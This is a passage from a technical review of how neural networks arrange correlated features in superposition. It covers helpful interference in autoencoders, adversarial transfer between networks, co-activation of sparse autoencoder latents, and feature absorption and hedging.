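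Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial features with words. They excluded common function words and took the 10,000 most frequent remaining words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They represented each passage of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs as a list of 10,000 yes-or-no values, one for each word. The training set contained about 1.6 million passages.

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. Each word i has a direction w_i in a layer of d neurons, and the network uses this direction both to write the word into the layer and to read it out. The rebuilt value is

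ReLU(|w_i|² x_i + Σ (w_i · w_j) x_j + b_i), summed over all j other than i,

where b_i is a bias. The sum is the interference.

Without the ReLU, the best possible weights are known. They keep the part of the input that lies along its d main directions of variation, called principal components, and discard the rest. Let e_i be the error that this leaves in feature i, with every feature measured from its average. Rearranging the formula gives

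interference on i = (1 − |w_i|²) x_i − e_i.

If the covariance matrix of the features has rank d or less, the data vary only within the d components, so every e_i is zero. The interference is then an exact multiple of the feature, and it makes up for the shortfall in the reading caused by the feature's direction being too short.

In an example that is not from the paper, ten features always fire together, share one direction, and each have a squared length of 0.1. When they fire, each feature's reading gets 0.1 from the feature itself and 0.1 from each of the other nine, for a total of exactly 1. The other nine features supply 90 percent of the signal, although the standard account treats their contributions as noise.

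Exclusive groups provide almost none of this benefit. The table, calculated for this report, applies the rank condition to the three distributions of 1,000 features introduced earlier.

| | Independent | Exclusive groups | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank of the covariance matrix | 1,000 | 990 | 100 |
| Variance that 100 neurons can reproduce without a ReLU | 10% | 10.1% | 100% |

In a group of 100 features with exactly one active, the values of any 99 determine the last. Each group therefore lowers the rank by one, whereas a cluster of ten features lowers it by nine. A network needs a nonlinearity such as ReLU to benefit from exclusivity, as it does with opposite directions.

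The covariance of real text is only approximately low rank, so a small error e_i remains. The feature directions can make most of the interference helpful, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove much of the rest.

### When training uses it

Prieto and colleagues explain why networks might rely on helpful interference even when they have a ReLU. If the ReLU has to filter out all interference, each feature must provide its whole reading by itself, so its direction needs a length of about 1. The squared lengths of m features therefore add up to about m. In the solution based on principal components, they add up to exactly d, the number of neurons. For 10,000 words and 800 neurons, the totals are about 10,000 and 800. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favors helpful interference, most strongly when the layer is small.

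In a test with 12 artificial features whose correlations were cyclic, like those of the months, the arrangement of the features depended on the number of neurons. With fewer than six neurons, the ReLU network arranged them in a circle, as a purely linear network did. With six to ten neurons, it arranged them in six opposite pairs, and six neurons are enough to give each pair its own neuron. With 12 neurons, every feature had its own orthogonal direction.

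The networks trained on Wikipedia followed the same pattern. With 200 neurons, the directions formed clear clusters of related words, like sports terms or proper names. With 800 neurons, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them. The months formed a circle in calendar order, both in the correlations of the text and in the directions learned by a network with 1,000 neurons. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so its squared error was 2 percent of their variance.

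The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" pointed toward those of the months they appear with. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network reconstructed it with a value of only 0.2. Words such as "December" and "day" brought the value closer to 1 when they were also present. This interference improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the validation passages that contained "Christmas". When a passage mentioned all twelve months, their contributions nearly canceled out.

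Rarer words depended on context even more. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In every passage containing "mbar", a unit of air pressure, words such as "barometric" improved the result.

Frequent words got more of the layer's capacity. As the layer grew, the representations of the months became nearly orthogonal, while those of the rarer Roman numerals still formed an ordered curve. In a network with 800 neurons, a linear decoder could recover only the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5. Another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that level.

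A word's position can be meaningful even if the network hardly represents the word. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed sensible clusters, because the network placed them along directions it used for more frequent words that occur with them. Finding "astronomy" among other sciences therefore doesn't prove that a later layer could read it.

The clusters and circles also appeared with a second collection of web text and in a two-layer transformer that had to list the words seen so far. But Prieto and colleagues say they have no complete mathematical account of when helpful interference dominates and when filtering does. Their analysis also assumes that the network reads each feature along the same direction it uses to write it, which real networks don't have to do.

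### Correlations and repeated training runs

If correlations determine how features are arranged, networks trained on the same data should arrive at similar arrangements. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a task in which each input contains evidence for several classes and the network has to name the class with the most. All the evidence passes through a layer with fewer neurons than there are classes.

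They compared three kinds of data. In the first, all inputs were independent. In the second, classes came in pairs, and evidence for one class always arrived with evidence for its partner. In the third, the classes formed a fixed cycle, and evidence for each class tended to arrive with evidence for its neighbors.

For each kind of data, they trained ten networks from different random starting weights and calculated the cosine between each pair of class directions. The table shows the correlation of these cosines between two networks, averaged over all 45 pairs of networks. A value of 1 would mean identical arrangements, apart from rotations and reflections.

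| Classes and neurons | Independent | Paired | Cyclic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 neurons | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 neurons | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 neurons | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

Pairing determined only the angle between partners, which was about 90 degrees after training. The pairs could take any position relative to each other. Cyclic correlations fixed the order of all the classes. The pattern held at every network size, although the similarity fell somewhat in larger ones.

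Sharing an arrangement of features also made networks vulnerable to the same adversarial attacks, which change an input slightly so that the network gives the wrong answer. Attacks designed for one network also worked on another 5 percent of the time with independent data, 33 percent with paired data and 98 percent with cyclic data.

Stevinson and colleagues also tested image classifiers, whose classes form an exclusive group because each image has one label. They inserted a narrow layer just before the output. With ten classes, ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified 94.5 percent of test images correctly with two neurons in this layer and 97.2 percent with ten. With 100 classes, 20 neurons did as well as 100 neurons. These networks choose the class with the highest reading, and this kind of comparison lets a large exclusive group fit in a plane.

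The labels all exclude each other equally, so exclusivity alone can't explain why different runs put "cat" near "dog". Stevinson and colleagues suggest that the arrangement reflects which classes the network tends to confuse. When they started from a network pretrained on millions of other images, it made almost no mistakes and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs, which supports this explanation.

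### What this means for computation

The networks of Elhage and of Prieto learned to reconstruct their inputs by minimizing average error. A gate such as an AND has a stricter requirement, because each of its inputs must be clearly high when the feature is active and clearly low when it is not, even in unusual contexts.

The autoencoder's formula shows how helpful interference can conflict with this. Adding "Christmas" to a passage without changing any other word raises its reading, before the ReLU, by exactly |w_i|². In the solution based on principal components, the squared lengths add up to d, so this margin averages d/m. For 10,000 words and 800 neurons, it is 0.08. If the ReLU filters out the interference instead, the margin is about 1. (This comparison is derived here from the paper's two norm formulas.)

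In the cluster of ten features, the margin is 0.1. The readout for "Christmas" is 0.9 when the other nine features fire without it, and 0.1 when it fires alone, so a threshold of 1/2 gets both cases wrong. If the ten features always fire together in the data, neither case occurs and the thresholded readout is always correct.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes "Christmas AND recipe" by adding the two readings and subtracting 1. When the "recipe" reading is 1, the neuron's output equals the "Christmas" reading. With the trained network's values, the output would be close to 1 in a typical December passage but about 0.2 in an unrelated one. A threshold of 0.1 might detect both cases, but it would leave little margin for noise. This readout does not meet the standard of ε-linear representation for any ε below 0.8.

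A high R² doesn't rule out such failures. If a word appears in 10 percent of passages and a readout predicts it with an R² of 0.98, the readout could still miss it completely in 1.8 percent of the passages that contain it. With a rare word and an R² of 0.5, the readout could miss the word in nearly half of the passages that contain it.

Stevinson and colleagues found attacks that show a similar loss of margin in networks that classify inputs. Their small networks were more than 95 percent accurate on ordinary inputs. Under attack, accuracy with a two-neuron layer was 98.7 percent for two classes, 31 percent for six and 11.1 percent for eight. Vision transformers classified only 12 to 14 percent of attacked images correctly, whether the narrow layer had two neurons or ten, so overlap is not the only cause of such failures.

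The difference in task may explain why paired classes ended up orthogonal in this experiment while "Christmas" and "December" ended up close together in the autoencoder. A network has to tell paired classes apart to find the one with the most evidence, and overlap makes that harder. An autoencoder can often use one word to predict the other when it rebuilds a passage. The two experiments don't isolate the effect of the task, though, because they also differ in their data and loss functions. The name-pair experiment trained networks to compute, but only on mutually exclusive inputs.

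Some feature geometry comes from computation rather than from correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction between pairs of large US cities. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities were correlated, but the network still laid the cities out like a map. Keeping only the two directions that held the coordinates and replacing everything else with its average reduced accuracy from 98 to 93 percent. Removing those two directions reduced it to 22 percent. Training a network on addition modulo 113 produced circles in the same way. A circle of months in a language model could therefore come from correlations in the text, a calculation on dates, or both.

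### Co-activation in language models

A language model's features aren't known in advance, so to study which ones occur together, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one layer. Unlike the autoencoder above, it expands the activations into a longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are nonzero at a time. Each latent has a direction, and the weighted sum of the active latents' directions reconstructs the original activations. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one feature of the model.

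In 2024, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often pairs of latents are active on the same token. They used seven sparse autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, ranging in size from 768 to 49,152 latents, and a sample of about two million tokens. They compared each pair's count with the count expected if the two latents were independent.

The counts varied more than they would if the latents were independent. Many pairs occurred together less often than expected, and some more often. Pairs that occurred together more often than expected became less common as the number of latents grew, and the same was true in layer 12 of the newer model Gemma-2-2B. Clarke and colleagues concluded that most latents are independent and that a small fraction form clusters. The size of the clusters depends partly on the method, which ignored links weaker than a cutoff and raised that cutoff until no cluster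 had more than 200 latents.

Their data say much more about co-occurrence than about exclusivity, which takes many inputs to detect when features are rare. In the larger autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, about 30 latents were active on each token. With 49,152 latents, an average latent is then active on 0.06 percent of tokens, and two independent latents would be active together only about 0.8 times in the whole sample. (This estimate is calculated here.)

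Some clusters combined exclusivity with co-occurrence. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, seven latents each responded to a different day of the week, and an eighth responded when the day had no space before it. The first seven form an exclusive group, since a token can name only one day. They are in the same cluster because each is sometimes active with the eighth. A layer could use this structure to compute "Monday AND no space", much like the ANDs between two exclusive groups considered earlier.

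Other latents were sometimes active together even though their labels suggested they were exclusive. One latent in Gemma-2-2B responded to "some of" and another to "all of". Both were active on "most of", and their relative strengths shifted gradually from "many of" to "almost all of". In GPT-2 Small, latents for different meanings of "how" were active together when the meaning was unclear. A block design that treated these features as exclusive would sometimes have two active features in one block.

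The measured correlation between features also depends on whether one counts co-occurrences by token or by passage. "December" and "Christmas" often appear in the same passage, but they are different tokens. Two latents that respond only to these words would never be active at the same position, while latents for the topics of winter and holidays might stay active together throughout a paragraph. Prieto and colleagues counted by passage and Clarke and colleagues by token, so their correlations are not directly comparable.

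### Overlap between active latents

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combined co-activation with the overlaps between directions. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a small language model, with 16,384 latents of which about 40 were active at a time. For each pair of latents, they multiplied three numbers:

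- the overlap between the two directions
- how often both latents are active
- the average product of their strengths when both are active.

If exactly 40 of an autoencoder's 16,384 latents are active on every token, the average pair is active together on 40 · 39/(16,384 · 16,383) of tokens, or about six in a million. This average depends only on the autoencoder's design, not on the text, so evidence of dependence between features has to come from how joint activity is distributed among the pairs.

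During training, the overall overlap between the autoencoders' directions increased, but the overlap weighted by joint activity rose and then fell. The autoencoders were removing overlap mainly between directions that were often active together. This resembles the nearly orthogonal sets that Elhage and colleagues found in a toy model, although the autoencoders' directions may differ from those the language model uses.

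The effect was clearest when each latent's readout had to be a unit vector in the latent's own direction, with no bias. The readout can then be correct for an active latent across many combinations of values only if that latent has zero overlap with the other active latents.

When Costa and Tolooshams relaxed these restrictions, latents that were often active together kept more positive overlap. A bias could compensate for the average interference on each latent, and the learned biases were close to the values the theory predicts. A fixed bias can't correct for interference that varies between inputs, which was also the problem with clusters in the universal-AND layer.

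Allowing separate directions for reading and writing had the largest effect. The written directions of features that often occur together overlapped, but each feature's readout responded very little to the others. Networks may therefore be able to avoid the small margins in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder by using separate directions. Doing so increases noise, as it did with the earlier readouts that ignore the part of a direction shared by a whole cluster.

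In these freer autoencoders, positive and negative overlaps between active latents totaled about 40 to 50 percent of the squared length of the reconstructed activations. They partly canceled, leaving a net 15 to 25 percent of that squared length. Costa and Tolooshams stress that an overlap's sign alone does not determine whether it improves or harms the reconstruction, because its effect on the error also depends on the activations being reconstructed.

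Latents that occur together also tend to have related directions. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) grouped latents by co-activation and then tried to predict each latent's group from its direction, with random directions as a control. The groups matched the geometry best when they were based on the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no values. For rare features, this coefficient is close to zero even when the features are mutually exclusive, as in the example with a correlation of −0.01, so the match is mostly evidence about features that occur together.

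### Absorption and hedging

A sparse autoencoder can distort the dependence it is supposed to measure. One example is feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. *Broken Latents* reproduces it in a toy model with four orthogonal features, one of which is the child of another. A sparse autoencoder with four latents learned the two unrelated features correctly, but its latent for the parent was active only when the parent was present and the child was absent.

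This happens because training penalizes the total strength of the latents to keep them sparse. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have orthogonal directions of length 1. With one latent for each, a text about a dog activates both at strength 1, for a total of 2. A single latent with a direction of length 1 halfway between them can rebuild the same activations at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The "animal" latent then has to stay off for dogs, which its readout can achieve by subtracting "dog" from "animal". The result is exact because "dog" never appears without "animal".

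Absorption makes hierarchical features look mutually exclusive. Suppose "animal" is active on 10 percent of inputs, including the 4 percent on which "dog" is active. The true correlation between them is 0.61. After absorption, the "animal" latent is active on only 6 percent of inputs, never together with the "dog" latent, and the correlation is −0.05. (These figures were calculated for this report.) Someone who used the latents to plan shared blocks would treat the two features as exclusive, although the model's features are active together on every text about a dog.

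Clarke and colleagues suspected absorption in Gemma-2-2B, where one cluster of latents covered the number words from "two" to "ten" but left out "one". The latent for "one" closely matched the general direction for number words, yet it was rarely active with the latents for the other number words.

Chanin and colleagues use the term hedging for a different error, which occurs when a sparse autoencoder has too few latents. A latent for one feature then takes in part of another feature that is correlated with it. A simple calculation, made here, shows how much. Suppose there is a latent for "Christmas" but none for "December". To minimize the squared error, the latent's direction should be the average activation on texts with "Christmas" minus the average on texts without it. This equals the direction of "Christmas" plus a multiple of the direction of "December", and the multiple is

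P("December" given "Christmas") − P("December" given no "Christmas").

If these probabilities are 60 and 5 percent, the latent contains 0.55 times the "December" feature. Co-activation counts then don't show the correlation between the two features, because one latent partly represents both. Hedging also affects mutually exclusive features, but the multiple is negative and usually much smaller in magnitude. For two exclusive features each active on 1 percent of inputs, it is about −0.01.

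Using more latents reduces hedging but allows more absorption, because more specialized latents are available to take over part of what a general latent represents. The decline in co-occurrence that Clarke and colleagues found in larger autoencoders may therefore reflect both finer features and more absorption.

Strong dependence can also prevent recovery altogether. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that its training method can recover all n features if their co-occurrence stays well below about 1/√n, and shows that this threshold is critical. Standard scores may not reveal such problems. Shi and colleagues cite sparse autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

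Latents that look independent may not have independent effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) trained sparse autoencoders while varying the correlations between known concepts. Each latent corresponded to at most one concept, though each concept was spread over many latents. Changing the strength of a single latent generally affected several concepts, even when the concepts were uncorrelated in the training data.

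### Dictionaries built for hierarchies

Matryoshka sparse autoencoders are designed to represent hierarchies better. They reconstruct the activations several times, first with a small set of latents and then with larger sets that include it. If "animal" is in the smallest set and "dog" is not, the "animal" latent has to stay active for dogs, because nothing else in that set represents them. This discourages absorption, but the smallest set has few latents, which causes hedging.

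*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses matching pursuit and tests it on vision models. Like the step-by-step decoders described earlier, the method repeatedly selects the best match, here a single latent, and subtracts its contribution. It could represent a dog by choosing "animal" first and then a latent for what distinguishes dogs from other animals. The paper argues that standard autoencoders favor directions that are orthogonal overall, whereas matching pursuit can store closely aligned features as long as they are not active together. Costa and Tolooshams's results suggest a less sharp contrast, since their standard autoencoders also kept overlaps between latents that were rarely active together.

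Matching pursuit can itself make features appear mutually exclusive. After it subtracts a latent's contribution, the remainder is orthogonal to that latent. Another latent whose overlap with the first is 0.95 can then have an activation of at most 31 percent of the remainder's length, so the method will seldom choose it next. (This figure follows from the geometry and is not in the paper.) If "Christmas" and "December" have closely aligned latents, the method will tend to report only one of them, even for a text that contains both.
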